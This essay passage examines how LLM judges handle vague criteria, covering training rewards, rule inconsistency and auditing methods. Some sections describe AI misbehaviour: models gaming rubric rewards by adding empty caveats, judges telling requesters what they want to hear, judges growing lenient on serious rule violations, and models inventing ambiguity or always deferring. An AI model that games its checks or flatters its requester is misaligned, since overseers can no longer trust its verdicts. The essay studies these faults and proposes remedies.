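This is a small study, with three disputed answers to one question and a single dissenter. The examiners also did not meet beforehand to align their marking, because the researchers wanted to measure how they differ without a meeting. Meeting might have produced agreement, but only by adopting a convention, since the regulation contains no answer to find. Larger studies have also found that judges disagree. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed 166 papers.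 One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and a larger repetition in 2021 found similar disagreement.

### One label from someone who would accept two

Even a single person may not have settled on one answer. A reviewer who thinks that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable for the Colfax film will still pick one if the form has only two boxes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the final version of their work on toxicity ratings, shows how much this can distort a comparison between people and models.

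Ignoring careless mistakes, the relation is *O* = *F*θ. Here θ lists the shares of raters who find each set of verdicts reasonable, *O* lists the shares who give each label when they have to choose one, and *F* contains the probabilities of going from a set to a label. On a yes/no question, someone who accepts only one verdict gives that one. If *f* is the chance that someone who accepts both says "yes", then

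*O*(yes) = θ(only yes) + *f* × θ(both)

*O*(no) = θ(only no) + (1 − *f*) × θ(both).

Suppose 20% of raters think that only "yes" is reasonable for the film, 30% think that only "no" is, and 50% would accept either. If the last group answers "yes" one time in five, 30% of the answers recorded on the form will be "yes" (0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50) and 70% will be "no". The table compares these raters with two imaginary judge models, each asked many times.

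| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | *f* | Says "yes" when forced | Accepts "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.2 | 30% | 70% |
| Model X | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.8 | 60% | 70% |
| Model Y | 30% | 70% | 0% | – | 30% | 30% |

Model X matches the raters exactly in which verdicts on the film it treats as reasonable, but when it treats both as reasonable, it picks the opposite one, so it appears wrong. Model Y matches the recorded labels perfectly but never treats both verdicts as reasonable. If an agency wanted to flag every project that at least half of raters would accept as DEI, model X would correctly flag the film and model Y would miss it. The usual validation would still choose model Y, because the 30% figure alone doesn't show whether half of the raters found both verdicts reasonable or none did.

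Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for every reasonable verdict (the response sets described earlier) and choosing the judge model whose sets best match people's. They tested nine commercial LLMs on eleven rating tasks. Judges selected by standard validation on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

That is the worst case, and it depends on an assumption about people. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets, varying how often someone who picked the negative label, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one. In an earlier version of the experiments with eight models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the best of the usual measures did nearly as well as response sets until this rate reached 20–30%. For the models themselves, the estimated rate when rating the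 fluency of summaries ranged from 10% to 53%. Real raters may vary as much, but finding out would require collecting response sets from them.

This wouldn't take much work, since 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to recover most of the benefit in the same earlier version. A simpler fix is to add a third option, such as "maybe", and tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable.

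A model that escalates a case should likewise let the human judge answer that either verdict is reasonable. If it asks McDonald only for a "yes" or "no" on the Colfax film, he may fill the gap in the criterion with his own values without saying so. With the third option, he can acknowledge the gap and then choose a verdict openly, as the official responsible for the decision.

### Authority without greater accuracy

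If both verdicts are reasonable, the argument for asking a person has to be that some people are entitled to choose, not that they are more accurate. An employer who decides that experience counts for half is setting the weight for a job that is hers to fill, not estimating a weight that already exists. A model that could predict her choice nine times out of ten would still only be predicting it. Similarly, if the Thai committee capped the disputed answers at 5 points, examiners would have to follow the cap whether or not 5 was the best number.

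People can also hold a human decision-maker to account, by appealing a decision or replacing someone who keeps deciding badly. Buyl and colleagues call using AI to apply ethical and legal norms an enormous delegation of power. They argue it is legitimate only with controls like those courts have developed, including openness about how decisions are made, human review, and a way to revise the system in response to feedback.

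But their criticism also applies to people. They compare today's alignment process to a "kangaroo court", and many of its annotators are human. An anonymous annotator who clicks on the better of two replies has no mandate to decide what "harmful" means for millions of users, and the people affected can't appeal. Sending an open case to a human in this position therefore adds very little authority or accountability.

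A person with real authority may also not exercise it. The humanities grants ended in McDonald's name, although he didn't know that ChatGPT had helped choose them. Accountability didn't depend on McDonald making each choice himself, because the court treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own. An employer who tells a model to use its own judgement about the weights can similarly remain responsible for the result, so she would be wise to look at the weights first.

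An examiner's authority also doesn't justify unequal treatment. Suppose two candidates write the same answer about the company director, and examiner A grades one while examiner B grades the other. Both examiners have the authority to grade, but a candidate who gets 1 point can fairly complain if the other gets 7. Buyl and colleagues draw on Hart's view that similar cases call for similar treatment. In this respect, a model that applies one reading to everybody does better than a group of examiners who each apply their own, provided that somebody entitled to choose the reading has approved it.

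So the argument from authority is much stronger for questions about the rule than for individual cases. The committee should hear A's reading before it decides how much an omitted section should count against a paper, because A may be right that a lawyer who misses the decisive exception hasn't really solved the problem. That is also a reason not to leave the question to a panel of models, which would probably never have raised it. Once the committee has decided, it matters much less whether a person or a model applies the decision to the next thousand papers.

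When nobody can write the rule down, the right person has to keep deciding case by case. The magazine editor's choices settle what suits her magazine because choosing is her job. If she is away for a month, her publisher can give a deputy the same authority, and the deputy may choose just as well. But a model meant to imitate her should not be trained on that month's choices, because they show the deputy's standard.

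## How developers instruct models and could train them

Habits from training affect how an LLM judge applies every criterion it receives. Developers train some of these habits deliberately, and several publish documents describing the behaviour they want.

### What the published rules ask for

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. One is "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." This rule covers two good responses when the criterion doesn't settle a case, which are to judge on a stated assumption or to wait for clarification before judging. But the rule is only a "guideline", the lowest of the Spec's levels of authority.

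Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), nobody can override a "root" rule, but users and developers can override a guideline, even just by implying that they want something else. For example, the guideline against swearing no longer applies if a user asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate. A developer whose software accepts only "A" or "B" has arguably overridden the guideline on assumptions in the same way, so that guideline is weakest in the formats where LLM judges usually work.

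OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new version tells the model to cover every meaning of an ambiguous question if it can, and to ask for clarification when needed. It reports that the new version also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and against treating a prediction of what a user would eventually decide as the user's own decision. A judge that picks a weight for experience and reports only that Ortiz won comes close to making both mistakes.

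Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under another default in the new version, the model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. It should not adopt a perspective just because it thinks the user wants to hear it, which is what McMahon suspected ChatGPT of doing for Fox in the case of the humanities grants.

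Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This matters for judging because a model can't learn how to handle the Colfax film from an example like the plastics history, where only one answer is sensible. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

Anthropic has moved from short principles to a long explanation. Its 2023 list of principles (Anthropic, 2023) includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which forces a choice on a very vague criterion. Another principle favours a response that asks for clarification when the model is unsure. The company's current document, *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), dates from January 2026. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow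 specific rules". Hart makes the same case for standards like "reasonable care". Like those standards, broad principles leave more discretion to whoever applies them, so it matters more whether the model says how it used that discretion.

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide models from 2027. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes its focus as human control over very powerful AI. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). That requirement could justify declining to judge when a rule forbids the judgement, but it wouldn't prevent a model from giving a bare "yes" on the Colfax film, because that answer doesn't work around any rule.

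### Why ordinary training favours a bare verdict

Training rewards can work against a developer's published rules. Suppose a developer trains a judge on the Colfax film, using answers from 100 people who could say only "yes" or "no". Sixty said "no". The judge scores 1 if it matches the answer of a person picked at random and 0 otherwise, so "no" scores 0.6 on average and "yes" scores 0.4. "That depends on whether the subject of a film counts" always scores 0, because nobody had that option.

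On a yes/no question, the more popular verdict earns at least 0.5, so the model does best by giving it, however evenly people are split. In the earlier formula for when to defer, this grader sets the penalties for deferring and for a wrong verdict to zero, so the threshold is also zero and the model should never defer.

Stating a premise along with the verdict doesn't raise the model's score, because the scoring program reads only the label. If the developer also penalizes long answers, stating the premise slightly lowers the score. And if the dataset keeps only the majority label, it doesn't record that the film was an open case, so the model can't learn to treat the film differently from the plastics history.

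Training on comparisons between whole replies could in principle reward a reply for stating a premise, because the person or model comparing them reads the explanation too. But this depends on the graders' taste. A grader told to choose the reply with "the most good qualities" may see a stated doubt as honest or evasive.

These incentives may be why GPT-6.1-sol usually left out the deciding reason when it picked a winner on TradeoffBench. But that experiment didn't test the cause, and models also learn from a great deal of human writing in which people make judgments without giving reasons.

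### Rubrics as rewards

Alternatively, developers can reward more than the label. In reinforcement learning, a model's answers are scored, and it becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. This is simplest when a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic. Gunjal and colleagues extended it to questions without a checkable answer by scoring each answer against a rubric written for the question. The reward is a weighted combination of the checks that the answer passes. They point out that training on checkable answers is the special case with a single check, whether the answer matches the known one, and a weight of 1.

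The method can work even when the judge couldn't have written a good answer itself, since checking is often easier than writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calls this the "generation-verification gap" in its subtitle. Rubrics also help where answers can be marked right or wrong. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes maths rubrics that penalize spurious reasoning steps, which would go unpenalized under right-or-wrong grading. It also cites work in which combining checkable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

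Developers could give an LLM judge a rubric that rewards a response for naming the premise that decided its verdict and for naming a rival reading that would change it. A model would then score higher for giving this information than for answering only "yes".

The model could learn to pass the checks without serving their purpose. For example, it could pass a loosely worded check on premises by adding "this depends on how one defines the term" to every verdict. Similarly, training on the standard rubrics in Meta's experiment on scientific writing would presumably have taught a model to cram everything into each section.

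A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of bad answers, and the model writes 16 bad answers to the same question. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. When one does, training makes the model more likely to write similar answers, so the model will tend to drift towards bad answers that the judge passes.

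Developers can make a rubric harder to exploit by replacing checks that nearly every answer has started to pass, and by having people grade a sample of the answers without seeing the rubric. If the rubric score keeps rising while the human grades don't, the model has probably learned to exploit the rubric.

### One rule or the whole rulebook

A judge can also read the same rule differently depending on which other rules it sees. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judge models on 500 conversations, using a simplified version of the Model Spec with 57 rules. They showed each judge one rule at a time and asked whether the chatbot had violated it. They also showed each judge all 57 together and asked whether the chatbot had violated any.

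In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice. When it was given the whole set of rules, it wrote "I don't see major violations" and passed the reply. Liao and colleagues give a starker example, in which a chatbot told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B flagged this as breaking the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when it was given that rule alone. When it was given all 57 rules, it classified the chatbot's reply as encouraging safe behaviour.

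A verdict is 1 for "yes, violated", ½ for "unsure" and 0 for "no". If breaking any rule counts as breaking the set, a judge's verdict on the whole set should equal its highest verdict on any single rule. The inconsistency rate is the share of conversations where the two differ. Depending on the judge, the rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

The judges could combine their findings correctly. When they had to list a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the list. But they read the individual rules differently, with a statistically significant shift on between 65% and 79% of them, nearly always towards finding fewer violations. Many of the largest shifts affected rules of style, such as "Be warm", but judges also became more lenient about root rules, including one on preventing imminent harm.

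It is less clear which of the two verdicts is right, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the Spec has no answer key. A judge shown only "Be creative" may fault a plain answer about tax, while a judge that also sees the other rules may recognize that plainness was appropriate. Lawyers read statutes as a whole for a similar reason. Some of the growth with the number of rules could come from false alarms. If a judge wrongly found a violation in 1% of its separate verdicts, independently each time, it would raise at least one false alarm in 2% of conversations with two rules and in 44% with 57. False alarms don't explain the driving example, though, where the verdict on the single rule seems clearly better.

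Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Prompting** gave mixed results. Forcing a verdict on every rule lowered inconsistency for Olmo-3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with simpler prompts, but raised it for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5.
- **Further training** cut the inconsistency rate of Gemma-4-31B from 71% to 38% on conversations it hadn't seen. The model earned more the likelier its verdict on the whole set was to match the one implied by its original separate verdicts. It changed 36% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 4% of those on individual rules.
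- **Rewriting the rules** helped without any change to the judge. One program looked for conversations on which the rules were ambiguous, and another revised the rules to remove the ambiguity. The two best revisions made 18% and 21% of conversations consistent and made 4% inconsistent. Both added rules about which rules take priority.

Rewriting a rule can increase agreement by making the rule weaker, as in the earlier example of the rule on torture and slavery. The program penalized rewrites that departed from the original intent, but Liao and colleagues still want people to check the result.

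The training result shows that a reward can change how a model judges, but not that the new verdicts are better. Liao and colleagues say they could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the verdict on the whole set. They argue that developers should explicitly choose which reading they want.

A model judging by a rubric may apply a check such as "writes clearly" more strictly alone than as one of twenty. Sending each check separately, as some software does, prevents the other checks from making the judge more lenient. But it removes context that should affect the judgment, so the rubric's author has to write any exceptions into the check itself.

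Tests of compliance with published rules can miss such shifts. The main analysis in *SpecEval* (2025) takes the rules, the model under test and the judge from the same developer. If the model and the judge have learned the same lenient reading of a rule, the test will not detect it.

### A proposal for training judges on open cases

Existing findings suggest a way to train a model to give plain verdicts in clear cases and disclose or defer in open ones. The scheme is a proposal, and its payoffs are illustrative. It has five steps:

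1. **Build cases whose status is known.** A program can write pairs of answers that pass chosen checks, as in TradeoffBench, or generate applicants with fixed scores. It then knows whether the criterion supports a verdict under every weighting it allows. For criteria like "relates to DEI", people write out the readings first, and the program combines facts that satisfy all, some or none of them.
2. **Pair each open case with a clear twin.** "Choose the most qualified" leaves Ortiz and Brandt open. Adding "experience counts for at least half" settles it for Ortiz. Since the twins differ in one line, the model can't succeed by learning that job applications are usually open.
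3. **Give the model room to answer.** The output has separate fields for the verdict, the premise and a question to the requester, and the model can leave any of them empty.
4. **Score the response by the status of the case.** In a clear case, a plain correct verdict earns the most. In an open one, the model earns points for a verdict on a declared premise or for a question whose answer would settle the case.
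5. **Test on criteria and formats that were not in the training.** A model that has learned only to recognize conflicts between two numbers will fail on the Colfax film.

The fourth step needs the most care. One possible set of payoffs is:

| Response | Clear case | Open case |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 1 if right, −1 if wrong | −1 |
| Verdict on a declared premise | 0 if right, −1 if wrong | 1 |
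| Deferral with a specific question | −0.5 | 1 |

The next table shows why training only on open cases fails. A developer who worries about silent choices might try it because those are the cases models get wrong. The table compares three fixed policies with a careful judge that correctly tells open cases from clear ones 90% of the time. The careful judge gives a bare verdict when it thinks a case is clear and asks a question when it thinks the case is open. All verdicts in clear cases are right.

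| Policy | All cases open | Half open | One in ten open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give a bare verdict | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always declare a premise | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Always defer | 1 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Careful judge | 0.8 | 0.825 | 0.845 |

If all the training cases are open, a model that always defers scores 1 and the careful judge scores 0.8, because the careful judge occasionally mistakes an open case for a clear one. Training would therefore reward the model for deferring without examining the case. If half the cases are clear, always deferring scores only 0.25. But if only one case in ten is open, a model that never discloses anything scores 0.8, almost as much as the careful judge, so training does little to teach the difference between open and clear cases. A roughly even mix separates the policies best, even if real workloads contain far fewer open cases.

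Scoring a needless premise 0 also matters. If a correct verdict with a needless premise scored 1 in clear cases, a model could score 1 on every mixture of cases by always declaring a premise, and it would learn to attach a caveat to the plastics history.

### Checking premises and questions

The rewards only work if the grader can recognize a real premise. A program can do this in constructed cases. If the model picks Brandt because "writing counts for at least 70%", the program checks whether Brandt wins at every weight in that range. The model gets no reward for saying "qualifications are subjective", because no verdict follows from it.

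A program can check a model's questions in a similar way. It gives a simulated employer a hidden weight, lets the model ask about it, and returns an answer. The question earns points only if different answers would lead to different verdicts. The model must then give the verdict that the answer supports.

The choice between asking and declaring a premise should depend on the situation, as the deferral threshold does. Some training prompts could say that the employer is available, and others that she is away and someone must fill the post today. Asking should receive a lower reward when she is away. A few prompts should also describe the rare conditions in which refusing is best.

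The most likely failure is that the model learns to invent ambiguity. With enough effort, it can think of a reading on which the plastics history relates to DEI, for instance because poor ventilation harms some groups more than others. The clear cases should therefore include some with tempting but far-fetched readings, and the model should lose points for raising those readings. People have to decide which readings are far-fetched, so the training can't avoid value judgements entirely, but developers can have several people make these judgements and drop the cases on which they disagree.

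Models can also miss a conflict because they score their preferred answer higher on everything, as happened on many of the MultiPref pairs. Rewarding the final response won't necessarily fix that. Since the program has the correct result of every check for each answer, it can reward the model for getting them all right before it evaluates the verdict.

Developers of a particular judging system may not need to train the model. Pan and colleagues' explicit rule stopped GPT-6.1-sol, without any training, from picking winners in conflicts it had recognized, and anyone can paste a similar rule into a prompt. Training matters more for requesters like Fox, who don't know that their criterion has gaps and so won't add the rule.

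### Rewarding an honest account

A program can check that a declared premise supports the verdict, but not that it was the model's real reason. In late 2025, OpenAI described a training method that could help. After answering, the model writes a "confession", a report on how well its answer complied with its instructions. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and that reward is separate from the reward for the answer, so a model that took a shortcut loses no reward by admitting it.

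A judge's confession could list what influenced its verdict, and planted cues would let the grader check that list. In the experiments that labelled one answer 2025 and the other 1950, the researchers could see whether swapping the dates changed the verdict. A confession should lose points if it omits the dates when swapping them changed the verdict, or if it blames them when swapping them made no difference.

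A model trained this way might still report only the kinds of influence that appeared in training. Developers could leave some kinds out of training, such as the influence of applicants' names, and test whether the model reports those too.

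## How a verdict on a vague criterion can be audited

Training can improve a judge's habits, but an employer, an unsuccessful applicant or a court has to deal with verdicts that a particular judge has already given. Auditing one means answering four separate questions:

1. Did the criterion support the verdict?
2. If not, did the judge declare the premise that decided it?
3. Does the verdict track the quality that the criterion names?
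4. Does it match what the person whose standard it was would have decided?

Suppose two LLM judges have to pick the most qualified applicant. One answers "Ortiz, with experience weighted at 60%" and the other just "Brandt". The criterion alone doesn't settle the choice, because the winner depends on how much weight experience gets. The auditor asks the employer, who says experience should count for 30%. At that weight, Brandt wins by 6.7 to 6.2. The second judge therefore matched the employer's standard without stating a weighting, while the first stated a weighting that differed from the employer's.

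The auditor then replaces Brandt's clear writing sample with a muddled one of the same length, and both judges still give Brandt 7 for writing. So neither judge tracks writing quality, and the match with the employer was partly luck. If the auditor combined all these results into one mark, the two judges would look about equally good, even though the employer can correct the first judge's weight but doesn't know what to correct in the second.

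### What each test can detect

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the candidates | A preference for whichever comes first | Preferences unrelated to order, such as one for bullet points |
| Repeat the run | Random variation | A bias that is the same every time |
| Paraphrase the criterion | Verdicts that depend on accidents of wording | A wrong reading that survives every paraphrase |
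| Substitute a rival definition | Cases that turn on the definition, and judges that ignore it | Readings the auditor didn't think of |
| Recompute the verdict from the logged scores and premise | Verdicts that don't follow from them | Wrong scores, and premises chosen to fit the verdict |

Swapping the order of the candidates is an easy test for position bias, but a judge can pass it and still have worse faults. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models and measured a position bias of at most 0.04 and a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose. An auditor should therefore reformat the candidates as well as swap them. Position may matter more when the criterion doesn't settle a case, because there are fewer other grounds for a verdict. On TradeoffBench's conflicts, one small model mostly chose whichever answer came first.

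Results on length vary more. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, 2026) found almost no bias towards longer answers in 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments. Soumik found that three of the five models preferred longer answers and one preferred shorter ones. An auditor should probably run this test on the kind of text the judge will see. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a published tool for stress-testing LLM judges, already provides some of the software.

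The most direct way to test whether the criterion supported the verdict is to substitute a rival definition. For the Colfax film, an auditor could replace "relates to DEI" with "is a programme or policy for including some group", then with "has such a group as its subject". The answer should change from "no" to "yes", confirming that the case was open. If the judge answers "yes" both times, it is ignoring the definition. The plastics history should get a "no" under both definitions.

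If the judge logged numbers, an auditor can recompute the verdict exactly. Feuer and colleagues did a statistical version of this by measuring how much each judge's own rubric scores explained its verdicts. To check the scores too, the auditor must rerun the judge with the full original prompt, because Liao and colleagues found that judges tend to apply a rule more strictly when they see it alone.

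### Edits that should change the verdict and edits that shouldn't

Most of these tests look for verdicts that change when they shouldn't, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would pass them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests whether verdicts change when they should.

Their criterion was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They made small edits of two kinds to sentences that matched their evidence:

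- **Edits that should change the verdict** made the sentence claim too much. Some widened its scope, for instance by turning "some" into "all" or extending a result to another field. Others made it more certain, for instance by turning "may reduce noise" into "reduces noise", or dropping the conditions under which the effect appeared.
- **Edits that should leave the verdict alone** changed the formatting, the order of the clauses or the formality of the language.

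A model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them, but people decided what each edit did to the claim. Three annotators read all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence was the edited one, and on average two annotators agreed 85% of the time. Chen and colleagues kept the edits that a majority read as intended, which were 246 overclaiming edits and 96 harmless ones.

They dropped two other types of harmless edit, both of which made sentences longer, because the annotators disagreed about them too often. One annotator thought that describing aerosols as "the artificially designed particles" changed the claim, and the instructions didn't settle whether it did, so the auditors' own criterion was also too vague to decide the case. Excluding those edits was reasonable, but it means this method tests a judge only where people agree about the effect of an edit. In open cases,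 an audit has to rely on the rival definition.

The judges, seven small or fast models, graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers set a cut-off that turned the grades into verdicts. Judges that change their verdicts often will catch more real changes by chance, so the researchers compared the judges at cut-offs where every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

| Judge | Kept its verdict when it should | Changed its verdict when it should | Gave the same grade when asked again |
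|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 44.7% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 30.9% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% | 97% |
| **Average** | 94.5% | 31.9% | |

On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. An auditor who only repeated runs would have ranked Claude Haiku 4.5 last, although it detected the most edits that mattered. Llama 4 Scout would have looked excellent, although it missed nine out of ten of them.

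The judges detected widened scope more often than added certainty (38.3% against 26.2%), and this was true of each of the seven. They did worst when an edit removed a hedge like "may", changing their verdict only 21% of the time. But they detected dropped conditions, which count as added certainty, more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit.

These figures probably understate what the judges detected. A judge may lower its grade after an edit without changing its verdict, which is a good reason to log both. Stronger models may do much better, and "goes beyond its evidence" is a more definite standard than "qualified". But the low scores are hard to dismiss because the human readers mostly agreed on what these edits did.

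The same method works for other criteria if people choose the edits. For "most qualified", the auditor could change the font of a CV, which shouldn't matter, and then cut the relevant experience from five years to one, which should.

### Why high agreement is weak evidence

Developers usually validate a judge by how often it agrees with existing labels. Chen and colleagues tested how much of that agreement requires understanding. They trained simple predictors on surface features of the answers, such as length, punctuation and short character sequences. The predictors never saw the evidence or context needed to assess an answer.

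Four of the five public datasets in the study contain pairs of answers with a label for the better one, so a random guess is right half the time. The surface predictor got 54.7% of the labels right on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. The range of 55–67% doesn't cover the fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, because it has ratings of single answers rather than pairs.

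A judge that matches 70% of the MT-Bench votes is less than three percentage points ahead of a program that doesn't process the meaning of either answer. The agreement figure therefore can't rule out that the judge, or the voters, relied on surface features. It doesn't prove that they did, since a more complete answer is often longer.

Correcting a bias towards longer answers can favour shorter ones instead. RewardBench generally keeps preferred answers no longer than rejected ones, so that a judge can't succeed by favouring length. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. Choosing by length comes closest to chance on RM-Bench, which presents each pair in three styles.

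Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how much better people do than the surface predictor on the same labels. If people do no better, a judge's agreement with those labels doesn't show whether the judge is valid. They also ask developers to state where each label came from, and to run the predictor on shuffled labels to see how well it does by chance.

Agreement can also be high because nearly every case has the same answer. *Build an expert judge*, in Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, gives the example of a test set in which 90% of the items are passes, so a judge that passes everything agrees with 90% of the labels.

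Real judges can come close to this. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models checking feedback recognized valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. If those two figures were exact and 90% of the feedback were valid, agreement would be 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.889, or about 89%.

Correcting for chance agreement exposes the problem. Such a judge calls 93.9% of the feedback valid, so even if its answers were unrelated to the labels, it would agree with them 0.9 × 0.939 + 0.1 × 0.061 = 85.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa divides the judge's improvement over that rate by the largest improvement possible, which gives (0.889 − 0.851)/(1 − 0.851), or about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This correction doesn't reveal reliance on surface features, because a judge that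 prefers longer answers for no good reason can still beat chance on MT-Bench.

Agreement between models has similar weaknesses. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) points out that models can agree because of a shared bias or a memorized shortcut. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. If the errors of five judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as averaging the scores of about 1.2 independent judges would (5/(1 + 4 × 0.8)).

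### Google's guidance

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes its three parts:

- **Internal stability.** Teams run the judge several times on the same output and calculate how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous.
- **Validation against people.** Teams compare the judge with human experts using chance-corrected measures, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test items are good.
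- **Several judges.** Separate evaluators each score one criterion, which limits the halo effect. Teams also run at least two different models on the same output and look for divergence.

This is sensible advice for finding an unreliable judge, but it only partly covers a vague criterion. Large swings may reveal that a criterion is vague, but a judge that always weights experience at 60% without saying so won't produce them. That judge also passes the second part if the human experts happen to use the same weight, and the third if a second model does. As Lagonsin describes it, the guidance doesn't test whether the judge stated its premise.

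Chen and colleagues predict that combining judges makes verdicts more stable without making them more sensitive to real changes, but they report no results on this. AICET's figures suggest that the rule for combining votes matters a lot. A majority vote among the 14 models reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, while rejecting feedback whenever at least four models objected reduced it to 2.8%. When most judges are too lenient, a minority's objections can catch errors that a majority vote would miss.

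An auditor should keep every human expert's vote. *Build an expert judge* advises developers with three or more experts to reduce their votes to a majority label, but with the Thai bar exam, that would have deleted examiner A's reading, the only sign that the regulation was open to interpretation. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* describes a better test set, which records a reason with each human label and includes both obvious and subtle failures. For a vague criterion, the auditor should add some cases on which informed people accept either verdict, to see whether the judge treats these cases differently from the rest.

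### The record an auditor needs

Auditors can run some tests on any judge they have access to, but to explain a particular past verdict, they need a record made at the time of the verdict.

| Field | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The criterion as given, with the full prompt | Check whether it supported the verdict, and rerun the case under the same instructions |
| The reading adopted, and its main rival | Repeat the case under each |
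| The score on each component, with the evidence for it | Find wrong scores and missing facts |
| The premise, including any weights, and when someone set it | Recompute the verdict, and see whether the premise came before the cases |
| The model version and provider | Rerun the same judge |
| Deferrals, with the question, the answer and who gave it | See which decisions people made |
| The person responsible for the criterion | Ask whether the verdict matches their standard |

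A record of the model version needs to include more than the model's name, because changing the judge changes the measurement (Yang, 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*). Chen and colleagues note that several companies may serve a model under the same name, some of them in a compressed form that can behave differently. They fixed the provider as well as the model and recorded which provider answered each request.

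The person responsible should be someone who can change the criterion. The name of whoever pasted it into the chat window isn't enough.

### Auditing the humanities grants

For the humanities grants, much of this information came out only through a lawsuit. The prompt and ChatGPT's one-line rationales survived, but lawyers had to question Fox under oath to learn that he had not adopted any reading of "DEI". A proper record would have shown an empty field for that reading before anyone sent a termination letter. Whoever filled in the field for the person responsible would also have had to choose between Fox and McDonald, who disagreed about the Colfax film.

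An auditor could use the descriptions and the three readings from the court case to separate plain mistakes from verdicts that depended on a premise somebody should have approved.

Paired edits would show what ChatGPT was responding to. Adding the word "inclusive" to a description of a new heating system shouldn't change the answer, because the project is the same. Changing "veterans" to "Chinese American veterans" in the Texas programme should change the answer on Fox's reading but not on McMahon's, because on McMahon's a programme can be about a group without taking a view on its exclusion. So the auditor can't tell whether the second edit should change the answer until someone chooses a reading.

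The auditor could also test McMahon's suspicion that ChatGPT gave the answers Fox wanted by asking "Is the following unrelated to DEI?" and seeing whether many more grants come out as unrelated. If they do, the wording of the question influenced the original answers. But a rerun on a current model would be only indirect evidence of how ChatGPT behaved in April 2025.

Even a perfect record of ChatGPT's verdicts would not show the officials' wider aim, which came out in Wolfson's testimony. An auditor would also have to compare the record with the final termination lists to see how little a "No" protected a grant.

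### Does auditing reward tidy paperwork?

An organization that expects an audit can tell its model to fill in every field. The model will readily produce a reading, a rival and a weight for each verdict, which will satisfy an auditor who only checks that the fields are full. The records might even make things worse, because a bad verdict looks more trustworthy when it comes with a neat premise.

Recomputing the verdict gives some protection, since it catches a premise that doesn't lead to the verdict. But a model can still pick a favourite first and then choose a weight that makes it win, unless someone fixed the weights before the applications arrived.

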